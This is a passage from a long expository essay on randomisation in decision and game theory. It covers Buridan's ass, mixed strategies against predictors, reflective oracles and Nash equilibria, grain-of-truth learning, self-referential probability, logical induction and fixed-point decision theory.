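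She can't protect herself from an observer who knows the complete state of the world and its laws and can calculate without limit, so no seed will save her if Death is such an observer. A generator also won't protect her against an exact copy of herself with the same information, since the copy will choose the same seed.

People often have to act without a randomising device. A penalty taker has no time to look at a clock, and many writers have doubted that she could randomise in her head. Icard traces this doubt, which Arntzenius shares, to Hans Reichenbach in 1949.

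Icard thinks the evidence from neuroscience is more favourable. A cortical neuron's average firing rate is a fairly reliable signal of, for example, the orientation of a line the animal is looking at. But for a given average rate, the exact timing of the firing fits a purely random process. One study found that the timing is a deterministic function of the neuron's electrical state, which its neighbours' inputs determine, so the apparent randomness may come from a lower level, perhaps from the behaviour of molecules. On this view, the nervous system doesn't have to generate randomness, and may have to suppress it to act consistently.

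Icard admits that nobody knows how much of this noise affects behaviour, or whether an animal can use it when it needs to be unpredictable. The penalty taker needs the noise to affect which way she kicks, without the goalkeeper being able to see the result in her run-up. It doesn't matter for her whether the noise is ultimately indeterministic.

### Picking and choosing

An agent with a fair coin may still feel that flipping it is a poor way to decide. Aumann wrote in 1987 that it was difficult to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin" (quoted by Icard). Part of the difficulty is that an action usually expresses the agent's reasons, and someone who shows heads because a coin landed heads has no reason for showing heads rather than tails. Icard describes such an agent as giving up at least some of her authority over what she does.

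Philosophers have discussed the lack of such a reason for centuries, usually using Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan held that when two courses seem equal, the will can only suspend judgement until circumstances change, and later writers invented the ass to mock him. Before Buridan, Al-Ghazali had imagined a hungry man faced with two identical dates. Leibniz denied that real choices are ever like this, because he thought the options always differ in some way.

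Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser took up these cases in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). In their terms, a person chooses an option when she selects it because she prefers it, and picks one when no preference settles the matter. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew draws out their answer to Leibniz, that picking doesn't require identical objects. Two tins of soup may differ, but a shopper's reasons are still balanced if she doesn't know about the differences or doesn't care about them.

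In a mixed equilibrium, the row player has to pick, because heads and tails are worth the same to her. But most people who have to pick adopt a policy, such as always taking the left-hand tin, instead of tossing a coin. Pettigrew suggests that this takes less effort than randomising. A policy of always turning left would also have saved Buridan's ass. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone 2014) lists randomising as one of four things an agent can do when reasons don't settle a choice, along with picking, deferring and judging.

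A shopper can safely follow a habit in the supermarket because nobody gains by knowing about it. In matching pennies, the column player gains by knowing the row player's habit, so the row player has a reason to toss a coin instead. That reason doesn't favour either heads or tails.

A coin doesn't always prevent the ass's paralysis either. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes drivers who can't decide for a fraction of a second whether to stop when a traffic light turns yellow, and he suspects that this causes serious accidents. A driver who resolved to toss a coin whenever the options were too close to call would first have to decide whether they were, and she could get stuck on that instead.

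### Choosing the procedure

The usual reply to the worry about authority is that choosing a procedure is itself a choice, and an agent can have reasons for it. The row player decides to randomise, to give heads a probability of 1/3, and which results of the draw will count as heads, and she can defend each of these decisions. If a taxpayer asks why the authority is auditing him and not his neighbour, it can only answer that his number came up, but it can fully explain why it draws lots.

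Philosophers call decisions about how to decide second-order decisions. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) classifies them by when the work of deciding is done and who does it. Some strategies require a lot of work beforehand and little at the moment of action, some require little at either stage, and some pass the work on to another person. Equilibrium mixing belongs in the first group, since finding the right probabilities can be very hard but following a draw is easy. Tossing a coin to choose between two tins of soup belongs in the second.

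There can also be procedural reasons not to toss a coin. Pettigrew discusses the presumption of innocence, which Ullmann-Margalit treats as a second-order decision about what courts should do when the evidence doesn't settle a case. Tossing a coin in such cases would be unjust, and convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A fixed bias towards acquittal is therefore better than a random draw, even though everyone can predict it.

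Aumann's doubt is strongest where the stakes are high but the options are balanced. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argues that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. A general's choice between two equally promising landing sites looks small because the options are tied, and big because thousands of lives are at stake. Icard cites experiments by Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen (2010) in which people were reluctant to leave significant, morally charged decisions to a chance device even when they judged the options to be on a par. He also notes that some people value the feature of lotteries that others dislike, which is that they cut the link between an act and any motive for it. This can make the result fairer and the decision less agonising.

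The general can explain a lottery to the soldiers' families if the enemy would otherwise have anticipated him. If the enemy had no means of anticipating him, the general would not have this explanation, because any way of picking would have been as good. So the reply meets the objection that randomising isn't really choosing, but it doesn't remove the indifference puzzle. A player still needs a reason to use the procedure, such as an opponent who might learn the player's habits or a memory too small for a better plan.

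### Obeying the draw

An agent with good reasons for tossing a coin still has to act after it lands. A mixed act might be a single option, which she takes when she tosses the coin, or a draw followed by a fresh decision about whether to follow the result. Sometimes she can reasonably ignore it. For example, a diner who tosses a coin to choose between two dishes and is disappointed by the result has learned that she wasn't indifferent, and may as well order the other dish.

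Disobeying a random draw can be disastrous against a predictor. In Harper's version of Death in Damascus, staying has a small extra benefit because the agent can visit her mother. Suppose the visit is worth 1 whether or not she survives, survival is worth 10, and Death can foresee her probabilities but not the result of a draw. If she tosses a fair coin and obeys it, Death is equally likely to be in either city. Staying is then worth 6 and leaving 5, so the toss is worth 5.5.

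Suppose the coin toss selects leaving. She still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she would rather stay. If the toss selects staying, she is happy to stay. An agent who reconsiders after the toss therefore stays whatever the result. If Death foresees this with 99 per cent accuracy, her expected payoff is only 1.1.

She can avoid the temptation by changing the probabilities. Suppose she stays with probability 0.55, and Death's forecasts follow the same proportions. Staying is worth 1 + 10 × 0.45 = 5.5 and leaving is worth 10 × 0.55 = 5.5, so whichever city the draw selects, she has nothing to gain by going to the other. Obeying the fair coin is also worth 5.5 on average, but this mixture doesn't require her to act against her preferences. It gives her no positive reason to obey the draw either, and if she is careless about following it, her real probability of staying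 will no longer be 0.55.

Most useful mixtures don't produce a tie of this kind. A player whose opponent has already committed may want to abandon the draw, and the agent with the urn may want to toss again. In such cases, the mixture is a single option only if the agent can't reconsider or can be relied on not to. A tax authority can arrange this by having a computer draw the names and post the letters before any official sees them. The man in Damascus could have himself tied to a camel whose driver follows the merchant's coin. Without such an arrangement, he chooses only to learn the result of the toss, and a Death who knows him well enough can predict how he will respond to it.

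## Reflective oracles and agents that model one another

A predictor may study agents that are also predictors. Suppose both players of matching pennies are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has a copy of the other's code. Each then has all the information that determines the other's choice. But the game has no equilibrium in definite actions, so the programs can't both predict each other correctly and both respond well.

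The programs also cannot run each other, because each run would contain another run and neither would ever finish. Ken Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) quote in *Reflective Oracles*. He wrote that a machine that knows its opponents' design can predict them, but it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

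Game theory avoids the problem by letting players use mixed strategies. It also treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players can instead be ordinary programs inside a world that is itself a program, if all the programs can call a device that sometimes answers at random.

### A device that may answer at random

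In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can call that same oracle. Each question names a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction t between 0 and 1. Roughly, it asks whether M returns 1 with probability above t. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

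- If M returns 1 with probability greater than t, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than t, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability is exactly t, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities. Separate calls are independent, even if they repeat the same question.

Without random answers at exact ties, the definition would contradict itself. A program can contain a description of its own code, so we can write a "liar" program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the liar returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and the liar would never return 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to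 answer 0, and the liar would always return 1. Both are contradictions, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

Other programs require other probabilities. If the liar uses a threshold of 1/3 instead, 1 − x must equal 1/3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 2/3. Another program might query the oracle twice with a threshold of 1/2 and return 0 only if both answers are 1. It then returns 1 with probability 1 − x², which must equal 1/2, so x must be 1/√2, or about 0.707. A reflective oracle therefore needs irrational probabilities, as some three-player games do.

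Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash also used. The fixed point consists of the oracle's answer probabilities for every question and the output probabilities of every program. As a program's probability of returning 1 rises past the threshold, the required answer jumps from 0 to 1. The theorem still applies because any answer probability is acceptable at the threshold, just as indifference allows any mixture of the tied actions in Nash's proof.

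### From one question to a Nash equilibrium

An agent with access to a reflective oracle can maximise its expected utility by asking a single question. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1, and that its utilities lie between 0 and 1. A comparison program E works out the utility u₁ that would result from action 1 and the utility u₀ that would result from action 0. It then returns 1 with probability

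(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The probability that E returns 1, averaged over everything uncertain in the world, is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes the action the oracle names. For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75 for the agent. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets the $20. The agent never has to run E, so it avoids the endless loop. With more than two actions, it compares the first two, then compares the better of them with the third, and so on.

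This is a CDT agent because E changes only the agent's own action and leaves the rest of the world, including any other agents, unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents interact, their probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. The oracle's two conditions amount to requiring that no agent ever takes an action worse than the alternative.

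In uneven matching pennies, let action 1 be heads. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the row program's utilities are 1 if both show heads, 1/2 if both show tails and 0 if they differ. The column program's are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the two programs show heads with probabilities p and q, their comparison programs return 1 with probabilities

(1 + 3q)/4 for the row program and 3(1 − p)/4 for the column program.

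The first is above 1/2 when q is above 1/3, and the second is above 1/2 when p is below 1/3. These are the same cut-offs as in the ordinary game, so the only consistent frequencies are again p = q = 1/3. Both values then equal 1/2, and the oracle must answer 1 to each program with probability 1/3.

The resulting play is literally random, but neither program decides to randomise. Each program follows the oracle's answer and, because heads and tails are worth the same to it, has no reason to prefer one answer probability to another. The requirement that the oracle be consistent fixes the probabilities. The players no longer face the indifference puzzle, but only because the theory assumes an oracle that already has the right probabilities.

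A player can't change these probabilities by treating ties differently. Suppose the row program sends the oracle the same query twice and shows heads only if both answers are 1. When one side is strictly better, the two answers agree and the program still chooses correctly. At a tie, the new rule favours tails, but the column program must still be indifferent. The oracle therefore has to answer 1 with probability 1/√3, or about 0.577, and the row program still shows heads one time in three.

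### Building an oracle from a game

The construction also works in reverse. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a finite set of questions about programs that call the oracle a limited number of times and ask it only about one another. They then describe a game whose equilibria give the answer probabilities of an oracle that is reflective on those questions.

For the program that asks about itself twice and returns 0 only if both answers are 1, the game has a main player whose probability of choosing 1 will serve as x. She gets 1/2, the threshold, for choosing 0. If she chooses 1, her expected payoff should equal the probability that the program returns 1. That probability depends on two independent answers from the oracle, so two copy players stand in for those answers. The main player gets 1 for choosing 1 unless both copy players also choose 1, in which case she gets nothing.

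The copy players must choose 1 exactly as often as the main player does. To ensure this, each copy player faces an auxiliary player in a version of matching pennies. The copy player earns 1 for matching the auxiliary player, and the auxiliary player earns 1 for matching the main player when the copy player doesn't. If a copy player chose 1 more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to always choose 0, and the copy player would then want to choose 0 too. The two frequencies must therefore be equal in equilibrium. With five players, the main player is indifferent only when x is 1/√2, which is the answer probability the oracle needs.

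For finite sets of this kind, anyone who can find an exact equilibrium can construct the oracle, and anyone who has the oracle can generate equilibrium play. This makes reflective oracles less mysterious, but it means we can't use them to derive perfect randomisation from a weaker assumption.

### Where perfect randomisation enters

The theory assumes that the programs' coins are perfectly random, that the oracle's answers are independent, and that its probabilities at ties are exact. The assumption about coins matters least. Fallenstein and colleagues let programs flip a coin with any rational bias, which the comparison program needs in order to turn differences in utility into probabilities. Without coins, it could sample the opponent's play and return whichever of heads or tails did better against it. The oracle's answers would then depend on how often heads beats tails but not on how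 much it wins, and both players would show heads half the time, as if the prizes were equal. But fair coins can produce any computable probability, and a program could even get fair flips from the oracle by repeatedly asking the liar's question.

The independence of the oracle's answers matters more. If the oracle gave the same answer whenever a query was repeated, the column program could repeat the row program's query, work out which side the row program was about to show, and show the other. With independent answers, the column program can estimate p to any desired accuracy by querying different thresholds, but it can't determine which answer the row program received.

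The answers to the two players' questions must also be independent of each other, or the pennies could match too often or too rarely. Independence also matters when two copies of one program earn a prize only if they choose differently. The copies ask the same question, so they would never win if the oracle always repeated its answer. With independent answers, each copy can choose each action half the time, and they win half the time.

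The hardest assumption to relax is that the oracle's probabilities at ties are exact. Suppose the oracle answered 1 to the row program with probability 0.34 instead of 1/3. The column program's comparison would return 1 with probability 0.495, which is below the threshold, so the oracle would have to make the column program show tails every time. The row program would then do better with tails, and play would return to the cycle of best responses. An error of less than 0.01 therefore violates the definition, even though the players would still be in an approximate equilibrium.

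### Learning to predict one another

These agents start with a complete model of their opponents, but real players usually have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each maximises expected utility and gives some positive probability, which they called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. If the set lacks those responses, players who respond well will be using strategies that their opponents have ruled out.

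Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3/4 each if both cooperate and 1/4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside the set. Adding that response to the set changes the other player's beliefs, and the other player's best response may then fall outside the set too.

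Leike and colleagues solve the problem by taking all the strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set, but only because the oracle breaks ties. A program can estimate the values of two actions to any accuracy, but it may never be able to confirm that they are exactly equal, so it can't follow a rule such as "choose heads if there is a tie". It has to query the oracle for the better action and accept a random answer if neither is better. A deterministic best response always exists, as the argument from averages implies, but typically no program can carry it out, even with the oracle. These agents, like the absent-minded driver, randomise because the definite plan that would do as well is not available to them.

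*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the construction to any finite number of actions. It also proves that the construction meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the earlier paper had claimed without a full proof. In repeated matching pennies, players who know the game and care little about future rounds eventually show each side about half the time.

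Wyeth and colleagues also explain why their result is compatible with two well-known impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet several plausible conditions at once. One of these conditions, purity, requires each random strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the set, that takes only actions the random strategy would take with at least some minimum probability. The oracle strategies break this condition. For example, one strategy uses a numbered list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle about what program t will do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the set is on the list. If it is number 50, the two strategies must differ in round 50, so it cannot be the counterpart that purity requires.

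Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if each player's payoffs are altered by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. Exact ties then have probability zero, so players who maximise expected utility never randomise. In matching pennies, two players who don't randomise can't both predict each other and respond well. Harsanyi used similar random amounts to explain mixing, but he assumed that they fluctuate and that opponents can't see them. In Foster and Young's theorem, the payoffs are drawn once and stay fixed, so they add no new uncertainty each round.

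Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games exclude payoffs with arbitrary real values, and that the oracle can create exact ties. Some programs on the list may never finish, which leaves some probability unassigned. The oracle can assign it to any of the possible outputs, which changes the players' beliefs about one another and can make heads and tails equal in value. The reply is consistent, but it makes mixing depend on an oracle that adjusts beliefs until the players are indifferent.

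Players who don't know what game they are in may fail to reach equilibrium even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two players in matching pennies, one of whom repeats a fixed sequence while the other always shows the same side. Each could do better, but neither experiments because each thinks that departing from its routine would very probably mean getting nothing forever. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis about its world at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1. The agents randomise deliberately to explore, and this randomness is separate from that in the oracle's answers at ties.

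### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents whose beliefs cover their own future actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent's choice of action can be evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons as EDT recommends.

The difference matters when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma above. A CDT agent's comparison program holds the other copy's choice fixed. Defecting is worth 1/4 more either way, so if action 1 is to defect, the program returns 1 with probability 0.625, and the agent defects under any reflective oracle. An agent that expects its copy to do whatever it does compares 3/4 for cooperating with 1/4 for defecting, and cooperates. The theorem about Nash equilibrium therefore depends on how the agents evaluate their actions as well as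 on the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge instead to a version of what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents.

They also propose an alternative oracle, because they see a drawback in letting a reflective oracle assign the missing probability of unfinished programs arbitrarily. Wyeth and colleagues rely on this same freedom in their reply to Foster and Young. The alternative, the reflective universal inductor, leaves the missing probability out. It answers questions about a single predictor, which averages the predictions of all programs that can call the same oracle. However, all agents using it must have the same prior beliefs, and each can make only a limited number of calls before it acts, which prevents exact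 planning over an infinite future. Reflective oracles have neither restriction. Both kinds of oracle may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold.

### One oracle for everyone

All these agents have to share an oracle, because a reflective oracle guarantees consistent answers only about programs that call that same oracle. Sharing makes no difference in uneven matching pennies, where any reflective oracle must answer both players' questions with probability 1/3, but it matters in games with several equilibria. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places and each gets 1 if they succeed. An oracle that sends both to the first place is reflective, and so is an oracle that sends both to the second. If each person consults a different one, they will go to different places, each wrongly certain that the other will be there.

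Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but find it hard to justify. They suggest that it is most reasonable for an agent modelling itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires two players to know each other's conjectures. A shared oracle meets a similar requirement by giving every agent the same exact probabilities for each agent's actions, but it doesn't explain how the agents came to have them.

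The oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. In the meeting game, a third reflective oracle sends each person to either place with equal probability, so they miss each other half the time. The definition favours none of the three. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of such a game has a reflective oracle that produces it, including equilibria that the slightest error would upset, such as the one in which two partners trust each other although guarding would be safer.

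Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but he has not yet studied the idea. The theorem still holds, since it establishes only that mutual prediction is possible and leads to some equilibrium. It can't explain why players would reach one equilibrium rather than another, because the choice of oracle already determines which one they reach.

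### What a computer can do

No program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities. A liar could then calculate the answer to the question about itself instead of asking the oracle, and return the opposite. Because this liar uses no randomness, it returns 1 either always or never, so the oracle has to answer the question with certainty. Even a rough calculation would tell the liar which answer is certain, and returning the opposite would make the oracle's answer wrong. The original liar couldn't do this because it had to call the oracle and got a random answer.

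Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. The program works through a list of all questions and assigns answer probabilities from an increasingly fine grid. At each stage, it runs the programs that the questions are about for a limited time and checks whether its assignments fit the results so far. If it can't extend an assignment consistently, it goes back and changes an earlier one. It has only finitely many options at each stage, so every assignment eventually settles.

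Wyeth and colleagues conclude that some limit-computable strategies converge to approximate equilibrium in every computable game, even if the players don't know which game they are playing. But a player who must move by a deadline can use only the current estimate of its strategy, and the theorem gives no bound on how long a good estimate might take to compute.

The difficulty comes from requiring one device to answer questions about every possible program. A much simpler device may be enough for a single game with known payoffs. If two programs would only ever play uneven matching pennies, their designer could give each one a die and have the program show heads when it rolls a 1 or a 2, but would first have to solve the game.

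## Self-referring agents built on limits and approximations

A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random with exactly the right probability, and no program can do everything it does. Other theories avoid the same contradictions without random answers. In them, a reasoner knows its own probabilities only with slight error, or accurately only in the long run. Some of these reasoners are ordinary programs, but the theorems about them guarantee little about any particular time.

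### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences, because the language could then express the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a language can still contain an almost exact account of its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

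Let P(φ) be the probability that a system assigns to a sentence φ, and suppose the system's language has a symbol for P, so that sentences can describe the system's own probabilities. Ideally, P(φ) would lie between two numbers if and only if the system was certain that it did, meaning that it assigned this probability 1. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is impossible. Take a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1. If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G and therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, so P(G) is below 1.

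Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction of the requirement. Their reflection principle is that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

A system that gives φ a probability of 0.4 is certain that this probability lies between 0.39 and 0.41, and between any closer bounds on either side of 0.4, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.4.

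Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), uses the sentence G, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

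When P(G) is exactly 0.3, the principle allows the system to be uncertain whether P(G) is below 0.3. Since G is the claim that P(G) is below 0.3, the system gives that claim a probability of 0.3 and gives 0.7 to P(G) being 0.3 or more. It is also certain that P(G) is within any positive margin of 0.3, such as a millionth. It can believe all this only by considering differences smaller than every ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such a system gives positive probability only to non-standard interpretations of arithmetic, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. In ordinary arithmetic, P(G) is exactly 0.3, so G is false.

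The principle also produces the equilibrium probabilities of uneven matching pennies. Suppose the row program shows heads exactly when P(column shows heads) is above 1/3, and the column program shows heads exactly when P(row shows heads) is below 1/3. If the system assigned a probability above 1/3 to the column program showing heads, it would assign probability 1 to the row program showing heads, and therefore probability 0 to the column program showing heads, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/3 leads to a similar contradiction, so P(column shows heads) must be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 for the row program.

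But neither program randomises. The system's probabilities are both exactly 1/3, so neither program meets its condition for showing heads, and both show tails every time. If the programs' rules selected heads at a tie, both would show heads every time, and the probabilities would still be 1/3. This is an extreme version of the view that mixed strategies describe beliefs, because the probabilities match the equilibrium but carry no information about what the players do.

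Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's theorem to prove that such a system exists. Their function maps a set of probabilities to all the sets that give probability 1 to the right intervals for it. A fixed point is a set that gives probability 1 to the right intervals for itself. Yudkowsky notes that the proof doesn't show how to compute one. Such a system can't give probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that it can't even give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* proposes an alternative in which some self-referring sentences receive only a range of probabilities.

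The tiny errors can matter when an agent makes a decision. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an agent choosing between a guaranteed 5 and an option that pays 10 unless a particular sentence is true. The sentence is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the risky option should be worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain to take the 5, and evaluates each option on the assumption that it chooses that option. The probability of the sentence given the risky option is then a ratio of two quantities that are both smaller than any ordinary fraction. This ratio can exceed 1/2, which makes the risky option look worth less than 5. According to the comment, the reflection principle does not rule this out.

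### A market in mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give up exactness in a different way and get a program that a computer could run. They wanted to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

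"Logical Induction" treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Simulated traders buy and sell these shares. A trader can be any strategy that a program generates in polynomial time. The market is a logical inductor if no trader who risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits over time.

Each day, the program looks for prices at which the traders, combined into one, can gain almost nothing. To prove that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged, just as it guaranteed that Nash's adjustment rule left some mixtures unchanged.

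The theorem applies only if the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. A trader who bought a share at any price below $0.80 and sold one at $0.80 or above would leave no stable price. If the trader's order shrinks smoothly as the price approaches $0.80, the price can settle there. The program finds the stable prices only approximately, but it limits the combined trader's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the total gain never exceeds $1.

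Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of sentences, one for each day, each claiming that its own price that day is below $0.80. They prove that the prices converge to $0.80. Traders could profit by buying the sentences if the prices stayed noticeably lower, because the sentences would be true, and by selling them if the prices stayed noticeably higher, because they would be false. The price has to be so close to $0.80 that no trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

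A deterministic program sets every price, but to the traders the results look like flips of a coin that lands on "true" 80 per cent of the time. The share of these sentences that are true repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80 per cent, although the theorem doesn't show that it stays close. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being a 7.

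The market prices claims about its own prices in a way that resembles the reflection principle. If a price lies inside an interval by a small margin, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that it does, and both the margin and the gap from 1 shrink to zero over time. The market also treats exact and approximate claims about its future prices differently. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its future price is below $0.50. The market gives the sentence a probability near zero conditional on that price being exactly $0.50, but about 1/2 conditional only on the price being extremely close to $0.50.

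These results concern infinite sequences of sentences, so they don't guarantee a good probability for any one sentence on any one day. A market whose prices were nonsense for the first million days could still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on its convergence rate are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory offers no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

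### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. *FixDT* (2023), a post by Abram Demski, describes fixed-point decision theory, a proposal in which the agent's only decision is what to believe. Demski credits the name to Scott Garrabrant and presents the theory as a collection of ideas, with no theorem to support it.

Some beliefs are self-fulfilling, such as the belief that a magic door will open, if the door opens only for people who expect it to. Demski therefore represents an agent's view of the world as a function that takes the probabilities the agent might assign to events and returns the probabilities those events would have if the agent held those beliefs. The agent must settle on a fixed point of this function, so that its beliefs aren't self-defeating, and if there are several, it should pick the one with the highest expected utility.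 Demski requires the function to be continuous so that a fixed point always exists.

Actions are then just events that depend on the agent's beliefs. For example, a robot's motor could be wired to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run. The table shows two possible responses from a later review comment on the post.

| Robot's probability that the motor will run | Chance with the steep response | Chance with the flat response |
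|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both responses have fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. With the steep response, 1/2 repels nearby beliefs. If the robot gives the motor a 51 per cent chance of running, the motor runs 64 per cent of the time, so the robot's experience favours hypotheses that raise the probability further. Beliefs near 1 move towards 1 for the same reason. With the flat response, 1/2 attracts nearby beliefs, while 0 and 1 repel them.

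Demski argues that an agent can probably learn only the attracting fixed points. If a robot with the steep response wanted to run its motor half the time, the right mixture would be a fixed point, but experience would keep moving the robot away from it. The trial-and-error learners in Newcomb-like environments can have a similar problem, since some never settle on the ratifiable policy.

If a motor ran with exactly the probability the robot assigned to its running, the robot could carry out any mixture perfectly, as game theory assumes players can. Every probability would then be a fixed point, but none would attract or repel. Demski thinks this too would make them hard to learn. Observing how often the motor ran would only confirm what the robot already believed, so it could not discover that other probabilities were available.

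A harmful hypothesis can also survive without being tested. Suppose there is a good fixed point and a bad one, and a hypothesis moves every belief halfway towards the bad fixed point. If the hypothesis has enough influence, the agent ends up at the bad fixed point, where nothing it observes can count against the hypothesis because the true hypothesis makes identical predictions there.

Attracting fixed points may also be bad. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The network could deliberately report figures 10 per cent too low, but viewers who noticed could correct for this. A motor could similarly favour whichever action was better, but it would then be making part of the decision.

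Demski describes his argument as a sketch of reasons for pessimism, not a proof. The reviewer is more optimistic, and outlines how an agent facing two systems, one that responds to the agent's beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin, could learn which one it controls if the relevant fixed points were attracting. The reviewer sees little wrong with restricting the agent to attracting fixed points.

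### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not allow an agent to ignore hypotheses it has never tested. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a specific reward for choosing it.

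A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must justify rejecting it. To do so, the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

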